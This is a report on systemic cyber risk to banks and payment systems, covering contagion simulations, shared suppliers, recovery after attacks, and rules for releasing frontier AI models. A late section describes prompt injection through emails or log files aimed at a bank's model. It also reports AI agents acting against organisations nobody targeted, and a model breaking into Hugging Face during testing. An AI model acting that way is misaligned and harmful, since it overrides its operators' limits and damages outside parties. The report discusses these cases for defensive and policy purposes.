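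On average, an attack on one of the five banks impaired only 6% of institutions, but these were often very large and held 38% of bank assets outside the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), put the average at 31% of the network.

These percentages are better read as the share of the system that would have unusually little cash by evening than as the share that would fail. An impaired bank may still be able to make every payment it owes. The economists could not observe how low each bank was willing to let its reserves fall, so they had to choose a threshold for impairment.

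The first simulation also assumes that nobody reacts. If B heard about the attack at noon, it could stop sending money to A, which would help, but it could also hold back payments to everyone else. In a second simulation, a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its net outflow passes the highest level it reached in 2018. Each bank that stops leaves others short of money, and some of them stop paying too.

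This hoarding barely changes the number of impaired banks, because a bank that holds on to its cash protects its own balance. The damage comes from the missing payments: on average, banks that had not been attacked held back payments worth about three quarters of a day's US GDP. Most of these were transfers between financial firms, which may be easier to settle by a backup method than thousands of companies' payments to their suppliers.

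Banks and authorities can stop the chain here in several ways. The attacked bank can restore its systems or find another way to send its most important payments. Other banks can use their reserves to get through a day. The central bank can lend to banks that run short, and regulators can suspend liquidity requirements so that banks don't hoard cash just to comply.

In the simulation, the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve can create $1 trillion of reserves, and has created more than that in past crises, but it can't restore a bank's lost records of whom it was supposed to pay.

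### From hoarded cash to withdrawals

In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry to withdraw because the bank can pay the first in the queue but not the last. If attackers disable a bank, it may be unable to pay anybody, so customers gain less from being first. But customers might run on a healthy bank that uses the same supplier, and trading partners might pull out of the parts of the attacked bank that still work.

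The Federal Reserve (2022) compares this to the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Drivers were unsure when fuel would be available again, so they rushed to fill their tanks, which made the shortage much worse than the attack alone would have.

Bailey moves from disruption to lost confidence without mentioning this kind of uncertainty, which links the two. Customers have little reason to move their savings if their bank's app fails and the bank explains why by lunchtime. But if 20 banks use the same software, and one of them has lost its records but nobody knows which, customers of all 20 have a reason to worry.

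Deposit insurance helps less in a run caused by a cyberattack than in an ordinary one. Insured customers get their money back if a bank fails, but a company that has to pay its staff on Friday needs its money by then. It might move its account even if it has no doubt that its bank is solvent.

Authorities can reduce the uncertainty by naming the affected banks or vouching for the others, but they first have to know which banks are affected, and attackers can stay hidden for a long time. Eisenbach and colleagues cite data from 2020 showing that financial firms took more than half a year, on average, to identify a breach. Governments could also declare a bank holiday, which would buy time for repairs but would cut people off from their money.

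False information could worsen the effects of a cyberattack. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, warn that AI-generated rumours and impersonation could increase herd behaviour in markets already under stress. For example, people are more likely to believe a fake video of a bank's chief executive when the bank's app really is down.

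Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of possible emergencies, includes a severe version of this chain. According to Martin, a sophisticated attack in this scenario overwrites data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances could withdraw money on a large scale. The scenario is meant for planning, so its inclusion shows that the government considers such an attack worth preparing for but is little evidence of how likely one is.

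### When many banks depend on one supplier

Whether an attack stays contained depends heavily on how many firms it disables at once. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The table compares outcomes when the banks' risks are independent and when they share suppliers.

| Arrangement | Average number of banks hit | Chance that ten or more fall together | Chance that all 100 fall |
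|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent banks, 1% risk each | 1 | About 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One shared supplier, 1% risk | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two suppliers with 50 banks each, 1% risk each | 1 | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared supplier, 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first three arrangements have the same average number of banks hit, but the danger to the system is very different. The independent banks have at least one incident in 63% of years, compared with 1% of years for the banks with one shared supplier. A regulator who counted only incidents would probably think the banks with the shared supplier were safer.

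A good supplier may well be more secure than a small bank could be on its own. But even if the supplier cuts the risk to a tenth, ten or more banks are still about 13,000 times as likely to fall together as when they are independent. Splitting the banks between two suppliers makes a total collapse much rarer but doubles the chance of losing at least 50 banks, so it makes a crisis more likely if losing 50 is enough to cause one.

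Eisenbach and colleagues modeled an attack on a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, using confidential regulatory data to identify its clients. They assumed that the attack stopped all the clients from sending payments. In this scenario, banks holding on average 60% of the system's assets ended the day impaired, counting the clients themselves.

The researchers also found that on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, disabling the right group of small domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would have impaired one of the five most active banks. These groups had 24 members on average. An attacker would need remarkable knowledge to choose the right banks on the right day, but a shared supplier could disable such a group without anyone having chosen it.

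Banks that have no supplier in common may still run the same software. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that AI makes attackers more likely to find and target weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time. If that happens, the banks' risks are no longer independent, and the first row of the table is no longer a good guide.

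However, the third row from the bottom, where firms that share a supplier also share its fate, could overstate the danger from shared software. PHP2Shell was in a huge number of servers, but differences in how people had set them up seem to have protected many. The IMF also said in May that closed, specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code, although it expected this protection to erode quickly.

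### ION, ICBC and the failure in London

Real incidents have so far stopped well short of the last steps. In January 2023, ransomware hit a division of ION, whose software many banks and brokers use to process derivatives trades. The attack affected 42 clients, some of which had to process trades by hand. The US derivatives regulator had to delay its weekly report on traders' positions because firms could not send it accurate data on time. This was the kind of supplier failure shown in the table, but clients could still process trades slowly.

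That November, ransomware disabled the New York broker-dealer of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit could not settle trades in US government bonds in the normal way, so a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The unit owed the bank BNY $9 billion until its Chinese parent put in money to cover the debt. The attack had reached the stage of missed payments, but the unit had a creditor that could wait and a very rich owner, and a smaller firm might have had neither.

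In March 2024, the Bank of England judged that these attacks and one on EquiLend, a securities-lending company, had not affected financial stability, but that they showed how disruption at one firm could spread to others (reposted by Publicnow, 2024).

Some direct evidence also supports the New York Fed model. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) cites a study by Kotidis and Schreft (2022) of a real attack on a US financial service provider, which confirmed the model's main dynamics. Banks that used the provider sent fewer payments, so other banks received less than they expected. Those banks used up reserves or borrowed, and these ordinary safeguards stopped the shortage from spreading further.

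A much broader failure occurred without any attack on 20 October 2026, when a power problem took part of Google Cloud's London region offline. The incident lasted seven hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 products, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). Most services at Revolut, a British digital bank, including card payments and cash withdrawals, became wholly or partly unavailable. The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who linked Revolut's problems to Google's.

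Customers of Lloyds, the delivery company DPD and the property website Rightmove also had trouble (Ingham, 2026, *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*). HSBC reported access problems that day too, though it is less clear that Google's failure caused them. Public bodies were also affected (CNA, 2026, *Google Cloud services down in UK; banks and public sector report issues*).

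A single fault in one part of one company's operations in one city interrupted banking, parcels and government services on the same morning. This is good evidence for Bailey's claim about concentrated suppliers but weak evidence for the claim about confidence, because the cause was easy to explain, the problem was over within a working day, and most people in Britain could still pay with a card from another bank. An attacker who controlled the same systems could try to prolong the failure or damage the data.

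Official payment systems can fail in the same way. Adrian and colleagues mention the February 2025 outage of TARGET, which handles large payments in euros, and a 2023 technical fault in CHAPS, its British equivalent. Neither involved an attacker, but both caused problems in important markets. A bank can in principle switch cloud companies, but it has no other central bank to use when these systems fail.

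### Why differences between countries matter

Revolut's customers in Singapore had problems because of a power failure in London. EconoTimes counted 27 partly unavailable services there. Singapore's authorities could not have prevented the failure by supervising their own power supply and data centres more strictly. Bailey argues that differences between countries in law, cyber capability and capacity to recover could make this kind of cross-border dependence more dangerous.

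One difficulty is that reporting laws differ between countries. Suppose one country requires a bank to report a serious attack within four hours and another allows three days. A bank in the second country discovers on Monday morning that it cannot send payments and, as its law allows, says nothing until Wednesday. Banks in the first country keep paying it for two days, and lose money to the "black hole" that they could have kept if they had known about the attack.

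Differences in capability matter because countries use much the same software but do not fix it equally fast. Adrian and colleagues expect banks in developing economies to patch more slowly, partly because they have fewer staff and buy more of their applications from small vendors. Access to good defensive tools is also uneven, since most of the world's banks are outside Anthropic's programme. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) called in the spring for close international coordination.

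The New York Fed study shows why a foreign bank's slow recovery would matter in the United States. When the study added the US branches of foreign banks to the groups of small institutions, the number of days on which such a group could impair one of the five biggest banks rose from 23 to 180. On half of those days, one or two institutions were enough. Many of these branches have few assets in the United States but make very large payments there. If a foreign bank needs a week to rebuild its systems, banks in New York may have to wait that long for its payments.

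Some differences between countries are useful, however. If every country made its banks use the same cloud company and security program, an attacker would need to defeat only one set of defences. Bailey should want countries to be similarly good at fixing and recovering their systems, and similarly quick to warn each other, while using different technology.

### How borrowing and high prices could make it worse

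A cyberattack could spread through markets as well as through payments and deposits, which makes the first half of Bailey's letter relevant. The FSB press release warns that investors' borrowing is interacting with high valuations and optimism about AI in a way that could amplify a fall in prices.

A fund might hold $10 billion of bonds, bought with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of borrowed money. If bond prices fall by 2%, the fund loses $200 million, a fifth of its own money. To return to ten dollars of bonds for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $1.8 billion of bonds. A fund with no debt would lose 2% of its money and would not have to sell anything. The indebted fund's sales push prices down further, which forces other borrowers to sell too.

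Such funds often borrow through *repos*, in which they sell a bond and agree to buy it back, commonly the next day, at a slightly higher price. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik, 2026) uses transaction data to simulate cyber outages at lenders in one part of the US repo market. The average simulated outage affected seven borrowers. The worst disrupted more than $100 billion of funding and raised interest rates across the market by over half a percentage point.

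The most important lenders in the simulation were asset managers, mainly money market funds, even though banks had worse ratings for cybersecurity. This matters for supervisors who concentrate on banks. An outage did the most immediate harm at 9 a.m. or 2 p.m., when many trades settle, but one that began at 7 or 8 a.m. could be worse if the firm was slow to recover.

The fund in the example could easily absorb the rise in interest rates, since an extra half a percentage point on $9 billion of borrowing costs about $125,000 for one day. Being unable to borrow at all would do more harm. If the usual lender's systems are down and no other lender steps in by the afternoon, the fund has to find cash, and it may have to sell bonds to get it.

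High share prices add to the danger because they depend more on growth that has not happened yet. In a simple and widely used formula, a share is worth

*D* / (*r* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the expected growth of the dividend. If *r* is 6% and *g* is 4%, the share is worth 50 times its dividend. If a cyberattack frightens investors into requiring 6.5%, it is worth 40 times, a fall of 20%. For a company whose dividend grows at 1%, the same fright lowers the price by only about 9%. The most expensive shares today are often those of AI and cloud companies, and a serious AI-driven attack might also lead governments to restrict the products that investors are counting on.

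Eisenbach and colleagues repeated their simulation with data from early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused panic selling, and found that market stress makes the payment system more fragile. In late February and early March, an attack on one of the five largest banks would have had an impact about 50% greater than in the rest of the year. If banks had hoarded cash in March, the value of payments not made would have been nearly three times as high as in other months. More trading meant more payments, and a larger share of them passed through the biggest banks.

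Attackers, including hostile governments, could wait for a bad day in the markets. In July, the Bank of England said that the likelihood of other vulnerabilities "crystallising at the same time has increased", according to Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026). In the pandemic data, the simulated impact of an attack began to fall in the second week of March 2020, as the Federal Reserve was injecting large amounts of cash. A central bank that calms markets for other reasons also makes an attack less harmful.

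### Why no cyberattack has caused a crisis yet

A sceptic can reply that this is hypothetical. Attackers have been trying to break into banks for decades, and Eisenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no cyber event had yet had truly systemic consequences for the US financial system. They simulate what happens after an attack succeeds, but do not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

The absence of a cyber-driven financial crisis so far is some evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than it may seem. If the risk were 3% a year, there would still be a 54% chance of seeing no such crisis in 20 years. Twenty years without one make an annual risk above about 14% implausible, but they don't rule out a lower risk that finance ministers should still worry about. The past is also a poor guide if AI is now changing the risk.

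Most past attacks, including those on ION's clients and ICBC, hit few firms at once relative to the size of the whole system, as defenders of Bailey's warning usually point out. One exception came in 2017, when attackers spread the destructive NotPetya program through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It damaged companies around the world and disrupted several Ukrainian banks, but no global financial crisis followed. Accidents have disabled even more firms at the same time, as the CrowdStrike outage did in 2024.

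A cyberattack therefore needs more than a large number of victims to cause a financial crisis. After the CrowdStrike and Google failures, people soon knew the cause, the data were intact, and nobody was trying to bring the systems down again. An attacker could take away all three advantages. The financial system has coped well with large accidents, which is reassuring about short failures with a known cause, but much less so about a long one in which banks cannot trust their records.

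Central banks have been fairly cautious about how much AI has changed the risk. In July, Bailey wrote to the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that success in simulated environments did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets (*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, 2026). He also noted that the most powerful models were expensive to run and that only trusted partners had access to them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee used three scenarios instead of a single forecast, because it did not know how fast firms would fix their systems, how the technology would develop or how soon attackers would get it.

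Two of Bailey's limits have weakened since then, because AI attacks have become much cheaper to run and open models are only months behind closed ones. The third still partly holds, because no one has shown that a model can take over a network guarded by a live security team.

Bailey also pointed out in July that hurried patching could cause outages across connected systems even without an attacker. Such outages might begin with banks interrupting services, as Japanese banks did over PHP2Shell.

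A successful attack on one large bank would most likely disrupt its customers for a few days and keep the central bank busy for a week. A crisis would probably require several important firms to be down for days, with serious doubts about their records, when markets were already weak. This combination is less unlikely than the separate conditions suggest, because a single supplier's failure can take down several firms and an attacker can choose when to strike. AI most clearly adds to the risk by making it easier to attack many firms at once. There is much less evidence that it makes damaged records harder to restore, and the difficulty of restoring them may determine whether customers are still waiting for their money after a week.

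## What firms are asked to do

After an attacker damages its records, a bank needs clean data, clean machines and a way to show other banks that both are clean. Among other things, Bailey asks firms to prepare for bare-metal recovery, to plan for several firms or a shared technology failing at once, and to make critical third parties resilient. Some jurisdictions already require much of this by law, but few firms have done it under real conditions.

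### Why a second data centre may not help

Most large banks have a second data centre that copies every change from the first within seconds. If a power cut, fire or hardware fault stops the first, staff switch to the second, a process called *failover*. This works well because the second site still has good data. But if an attacker adds an extra digit to every transfer, the second site copies the wrong amounts too.

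A CPMI-IOSCO industry working group that included the clearing house LCH, the securities depository Euroclear and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied this problem for financial market infrastructure. Its paper, *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* (2021), rates methods of recovering from an attack that corrupts the data at every site. Failover to another site does not work in that case. Most of the other methods might, but the group's members had not put them in place, partly because the methods were complex and corruption spreads to the copies so quickly.

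The group also considered a second system built on different technology, which an attacker would have to defeat separately. It judged this impractical because the two systems would have to process every transaction identically, which would be very expensive, and the second would add its own vulnerabilities.

An accident in May 2024 had a similar effect. Because of a set-up error, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The deletion also removed the duplicate UniSuper kept in case the main copy failed. The fund recovered from separate backups, but members could not get into their accounts for about a week.

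### Rebuilding a bank from empty machines

Suppose attackers have spent two months inside a medium-sized bank and then encrypt its servers on a Wednesday afternoon. A bare-metal recovery would go roughly like this:

1. **Isolated backups.** The bank fetches copies of its data from a vault that attackers could not reach from its ordinary network. A good vault has its own passwords and accepts new files but does not let anyone change or delete old ones.
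2. **Clean machines.** Staff wipe or replace the servers, then install the operating systems and banking programs from original copies. They avoid restoring a complete image of last week's server, because it could contain the attackers' program.
3. **New identity systems.** Staff rebuild the directory that decides who can log in to what. If the attackers controlled the old one, the bank cannot trust any account in it, including those of the people doing the repairs.
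4. **Checked data.** Staff look for the latest backup from before the attackers altered anything, and test whether the balances in it add up.
5. **Reconciliation.** Tuesday night's backup lacks Wednesday's payments. The bank compares its records with those of other banks and the payment system, and re-enters what is missing.
6. **Reconnection.** Other firms have cut the bank off to protect themselves, and want evidence that the attackers are gone before they let it back in.

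The directory in the third step is easy to overlook. In 2017, NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the directory at the shipping company Maersk. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline, and staff had to carry it to Britain before they could rebuild the rest.

Reconciliation can take a lot of work even when it goes well. If the bank made two million payments on Wednesday and a program matches 99.9% of them, people have to resolve the other 2,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 333 hours, or a full day for around 40 people.

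The hardest decision is which backup to trust. The attackers were inside the bank's systems for 60 days, so any of the last 60 nightly copies might contain false records. The bank may restore false records if it uses last night's copy, but if it goes back 60 days, it has to re-enter about 120 million payments. The programs are less of a problem because the bank reinstalls them from original copies.

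Some banks have only recently planned for this. Cutover, which sells software for managing recoveries, describes a multinational bank whose disaster plans mainly assumed its existing data was good. The bank's regulator wanted proof that it could also recover from an attack that got past its defences.

### How long a rebuild takes

Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Patelco, a California credit union with about half a million members, took about two weeks to restore its main services after a ransomware attack in 2024. A large bank has more staff than Patelco, but it also has more systems to restore and must reconcile its records with more counterparties.

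International standards expect market infrastructure to resume within two hours of a disruption, even after an extreme cyberattack. *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* (2023), which the American securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, wrote with the consultancy Protiviti, argues against such fixed deadlines. Although a firm can rehearse and time a bare-metal rebuild, it cannot know in advance how long it will take to find and remove the attackers, or how much data it will have to repair.

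SIFMA recommends that firms use practice to shorten the rebuild. If a firm has 24 hours before a failure does serious damage, cutting the rebuild from 18 hours to eight leaves 16 hours for the unpredictable work instead of six. SIFMA also recommends restoring a reduced service first. A bank might restart salary payments and card purchases long before it accepts new mortgage applications.

SIFMA has an interest in objecting, because its members would have to meet the deadlines, but the Bank of England reached a similar conclusion after its first cyber stress test. It accepted that rushing to recover by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline. The industry working group also thought that recovery within two hours would be very hard after serious data damage, even with heavy investment. For attacks confined to one data centre, it considered same-day recovery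 more realistic.

However, if everyone treats a deadline as an aspiration, firms have little reason to spend money on meeting it. Supervisors could instead set a strict time limit for the rebuild, which firms can test, and judge the rest case by case.

### What the rules already require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to what Bailey asks. In the UK, a firm must set an *impact tolerance* for each important service and show that it can stay within it. The tolerance is the longest the service can be disrupted before the disruption causes intolerable harm. US supervisors rely more on guidance and examinations.

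| | Recovery | Testing | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Restore data on systems separate from the original ones, then check and reconcile it | Yearly tests of recovery plans, and simulated live attacks on the most important firms at least every three years | Authorities oversee designated suppliers directly and can impose penalties |
| UK | Stay within impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios | Scenario tests for all covered firms, and simulated live attacks on the largest | Regulators can make rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates |
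| US | Mostly guidance for banks, with stricter expectations for clearing and settlement | Exercises, which supervisors encourage | Supervisors can examine companies that perform services for banks |

For a bank in Frankfurt, bare-metal recovery is a more demanding version of an existing duty. DORA requires separate systems for restoring data, while Bailey asks for a rebuild in which firms trust nothing from before the attack. The letter adds more in countries with weaker rules. The FSB consulted on *Effective Practices for Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2020) more than six years ago.

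His request about simultaneous failures goes further beyond existing rules. Those rules mostly require each firm to plan for its own services, and a plan that works for one bank may not work for 30 at once. Suppose 30 banks have hired the same recovery company, which has five teams, and each team needs a week per rebuild. The last five banks would wait five weeks for help.

Firms can also be unprepared even when a rule is in place. In Britain, professional testers attack the live systems of large financial firms under a programme called CBEST. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that these tests still found weak patching and weak controls on who can log in. Weak login controls help attackers get in and make it more likely that the bank will have to rebuild its directory afterwards.

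### Tests of what happens when many firms fail

Authorities and industry groups have rehearsed several of the situations Bailey describes. In 2022 the Bank of England tested how firms would cope with corrupted data in a retail payment system. One lesson, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, was that firms should plan both to find another way to send payments and to reduce the harm to customers. For example, a bank could lend money to a customer whose salary has not arrived.

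The 2024 test dealt with settlement and had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one (Financial Institutions News, *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*). Participants modelled and responded to scenarios well, but did not fully understand how their own decisions could threaten financial stability.

Disconnection is one such decision. If a bank hears that the settlement system may be under attack, it protects itself by disconnecting. But if 40 banks disconnect over a false alarm, they stop settlement themselves. Firms may also have no alternative to the settlement system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) warns that wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial firms, may be impossible to move to another service.

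The European Central Bank ran its own test in 2024, asking 109 banks how they would respond if an attack damaged the databases of their core systems. It also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test. The banks had plans but needed to improve them. *数字风险监管* (Supervising Digital Risk), a Bank for International Settlements paper on the test, notes that the test had no direct effect on the capital banks must hold and that individual results stayed confidential. Confidentiality may have made banks more honest, but it also prevents a bank's trading partners from using the results to judge whether it would recover.

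Two industry exercises were closer to Bailey's "more severe scenarios". SIMEX 24, in Britain, simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole financial sector would have to shut down and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. In November 2025, SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure and a state-backed attack using a previously unknown flaw. Mondo Visione's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026) describes resources as "stretched thin", the same problem that firms face when they share one recovery company.

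These exercises help firms find out who has to call whom and which decisions nobody has authority to make. They are much weaker evidence of how long a rebuild takes, because participants mostly discuss the damage instead of repairing it. A firm cannot safely corrupt its live data to measure that time, and SIFMA itself argues that no test can reproduce the recovery time of a real event.

The Bank of England's current test is the most relevant to the letter. It began in April 2026, before Bailey's letter, and uses a scenario in which a cloud company and other third parties fail. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank will not publish its findings until the summer of 2027, by which time attackers may have open models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

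Firms also have to agree on when to reconnect. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small Indian banks. The national operator of retail payments cut C-Edge off to protect everyone else, which left customers of about 300 banks unable to make some payments. The operator restored the connection about a day later, after checks.

Without an agreed procedure, each client of a compromised supplier may ask for different evidence, and the supplier's staff may spend their time answering questionnaires instead of making repairs. SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) offers a common procedure, and a British industry group has based its own version on it. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* encourages countries to use the same concepts and terms. Agreeing on a procedure in advance takes little effort and could save days, so it is one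 of the easier parts of Bailey's request to meet.

### Making suppliers resilient

Bailey's third request is the hardest for a bank to carry out, because the work has to happen at another company. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2025 involved a third party, according to BCLP's *Cyber resilience in financial services*. A bank can ask a supplier how it would recover, write requirements into the contract and plan how to leave. But a bank that pays a cloud company $200,000 a year will not get special terms or a visit to the data centre.

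A bank also has limited reasons to pay for an alternative. Suppose a second cloud supplier would cost it $5 million a year but reduce expected annual losses by $3 million for the bank and $10 million for other firms. The financial system would gain, but the bank would lose $2 million a year. Adrian and colleagues similarly cite limited private incentives as one reason for governments to get involved.

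Legislation can partly make up for weak bargaining power. DORA requires contracts for critical services to include rights to inspect the supplier and exit arrangements, so a small bank does not have to negotiate these terms on its own. In November 2025, the EU authorities designated 19 suppliers for direct oversight, including the main American cloud companies. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to report, within hours, flaws that attackers are exploiting.

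European authorities still face calls to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies, according to *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026). A right to inspect a supplier is little help to a bank that needs a patch the same day, and switching suppliers could take years.

Recovery is also relatively expensive for small firms. If a vault and a set of clean machines cost $3 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the budget of a bank that spends $3 billion a year on running its business, but 15% for a bank that spends $20 million. Small banks can share the cost. In the United States, an industry body called Sheltered Harbor sets a standard for storing account data so that another institution could give customers access to their money. Sharing is sensible, but a vault company used by many small banks becomes another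 critical third party.

### Frontier models inside a bank

Banks can use frontier models to look for flaws in their own code, sort through alerts and write patches. JPMorganChase was among the first to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, but banks have published little about what they found with it. The best-known result is that one bank stopped a $1.5 million fraud, which has little to do with financial stability.

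Some bank chiefs resent having to pay for this help. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Drawing on the Financial Times, Dong (2026) reports in *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* that the chiefs of two other large banks privately feel the same. Another chief executive said their bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except defending against the weaknesses that frontier models expose.

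Dimon's comparison is only partly fair. The flaws were already in banks' software, and an attacker might have found them without AI. But AI developers made them much easier to find, and now sell the best tool for dealing with the consequences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had taken "pro-safety and commercially costly" steps, such as delaying the release of Mythos.

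The work could take money and staff from other plans. An executive at a big American bank expects updating its systems to cost more than the bank had promised to save through AI, Dong reports. HSBC has told staff that it is redirecting its technology teams towards protection from cyberattacks. Boston Consulting Group estimates that overhauling security systems could cost banks worldwide $25 billion if they have to do it early, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly change. Much of that concern is about encryption, and a bank may need the same engineers for that work and for practising a bare-metal recovery.

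Running such a model inside a bank also creates new risks. To search thoroughly for flaws, the model needs the bank's source code and perhaps its passwords. It may then list serious flaws, some with working exploits, faster than staff can fix them, and the list would be very valuable to a thief. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email or a log file for the model to read and follow. At Binance, hackers took over an AI tool that the company had connected to its systems.

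The model could also do harm without an attacker. The AI Security Institute's agents acted against outside organisations that nobody had told them to target, and a bank's network is connected to many outside organisations. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between what a model can do, what it can access and what the firm intends it to do. A bank might let a model read all of its code and suggest patches, but have a person install them.

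Letting a model act alone can speed up the response to a fast attack, but it can also disconnect many machines by mistake. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which five are real attacks, and a model catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If it disconnects a machine every time it flags an alert, it will make about 55 disconnections a day, around 50 of them mistaken. That may be acceptable for office laptops, which staff can reconnect in minutes, but not for the servers that send payments.

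The FSB may be able to help here, since it is reportedly examining how firms can use frontier models safely for defence. Firms also face conflicting requirements to act quickly and to test every change. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, notes in a July report (ESRB (2026)) that required testing and approval can slow defensive measures. A bank will lose less time in an attack if it has already agreed with its supervisor which tests it can skip for which emergency changes.

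Unequal access to the models is harder to solve. The ESRB warns that some institutions are more exposed because they have fewer resources, and that the EU depends on AI developers based elsewhere. A bank without access to the strongest models can wait some months for an open one of similar ability, but criminals can download that model the same day, so the bank gets no head start. Competitors with early access will have had months to find and fix their own flaws.

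## What authorities are asked to do, and what has followed

Bailey's requests to firms mostly extend existing rules, but his request to governments has far fewer rules to build on. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) asks authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" and lets them decide how.

Bailey had been a little more specific in July, after a Daily Mail article called the Bank of England's cyber defences unsophisticated. He replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026) that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination in testing frontier models "before wider deployment", since no country can isolate itself from the risks. So testing before release is very probably part of what he wants. He did not explain who should do the testing or what should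 happen to a model that does badly.

### What a release protocol could contain

The main elements have existed for years. Partnership on AI's *PAI is collaboratively developing shared protocols for large-scale AI model safety* describes a 2023 workshop where experts from companies, universities and non-profits began writing common rules. They started from a list of steps between building a model and offering it to users, including testing, monitoring and possibly halting deployment. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, advised developers to assess a model's risks before training it and again before deploying it.

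Under a protocol, a company that has just trained a model better than any other at finding software flaws might have to give a government institute access to it some weeks before launch. The institute would test the model on cyber ranges, with its safeguards off to learn what it can do and with them on to learn what a determined customer could get out of it.

The protocol would also have to fix in advance which results lead to which consequences. Otherwise the company can launch the model regardless of what the testers report. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Bailey's letter, and AISI published the model's results on its hardest range about three months later. AISI may have shared findings privately before then, but banks could not use them to prepare.

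If the tests went badly, the company could release the model in stages. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2024) includes a category for frontier models that people can use only on servers the developer or its partners control. Nobody outside can copy such a model, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview worked roughly this way, but Anthropic designed the stages and chose the participants itself.

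A protocol could also require a warning to defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software and the operators of payment systems. How much the warning helps depends on how fast they can act. Suppose the new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in software that banks use, and defenders can fix 20 a day. They could fix 600 in a 30-day head start, but fixing them all would take 150 days, or 75 if they learned to fix 40 a day. A fixed delay could therefore easily be too short to help much or longer than defenders need.

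Finally, someone needs the power to delay a release. In 2024, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. But each company judges for itself what is sufficient, and one that holds back alone may lose customers to rivals. Fitzgerald mentions an open letter in which more than 1,300 technology workers warned that the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of progress at the frontier.

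Controls on release would come too late for some accidents. This summer, during a security test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Delaying the model's launch would not have prevented it. Bailey writes of protocols for the "development, release and deployment" of models, so he may want controls that begin before release.

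### Why financial regulators cannot impose one alone

A bank supervisor's power comes mainly from the bank's licence. The supervisor can order a bank to stop using a model, or to test it more carefully before using it. Neither order affects a criminal who uses the same model to attack the bank.

Regulators in the EU and the UK can also oversee critical third parties, and an AI developer could become one if enough banks relied on it. The regulator could then influence how reliably the developer serves banks, but would have no control over who else may use the model, or over models that no bank uses.

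Financial authorities are also short of expertise. Few central banks could build something like Zero Energy, and the people who know most about attacks usually work for intelligence and cyber agencies. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so a supervisor in Frankfurt or Singapore would be trying to control foreign companies.

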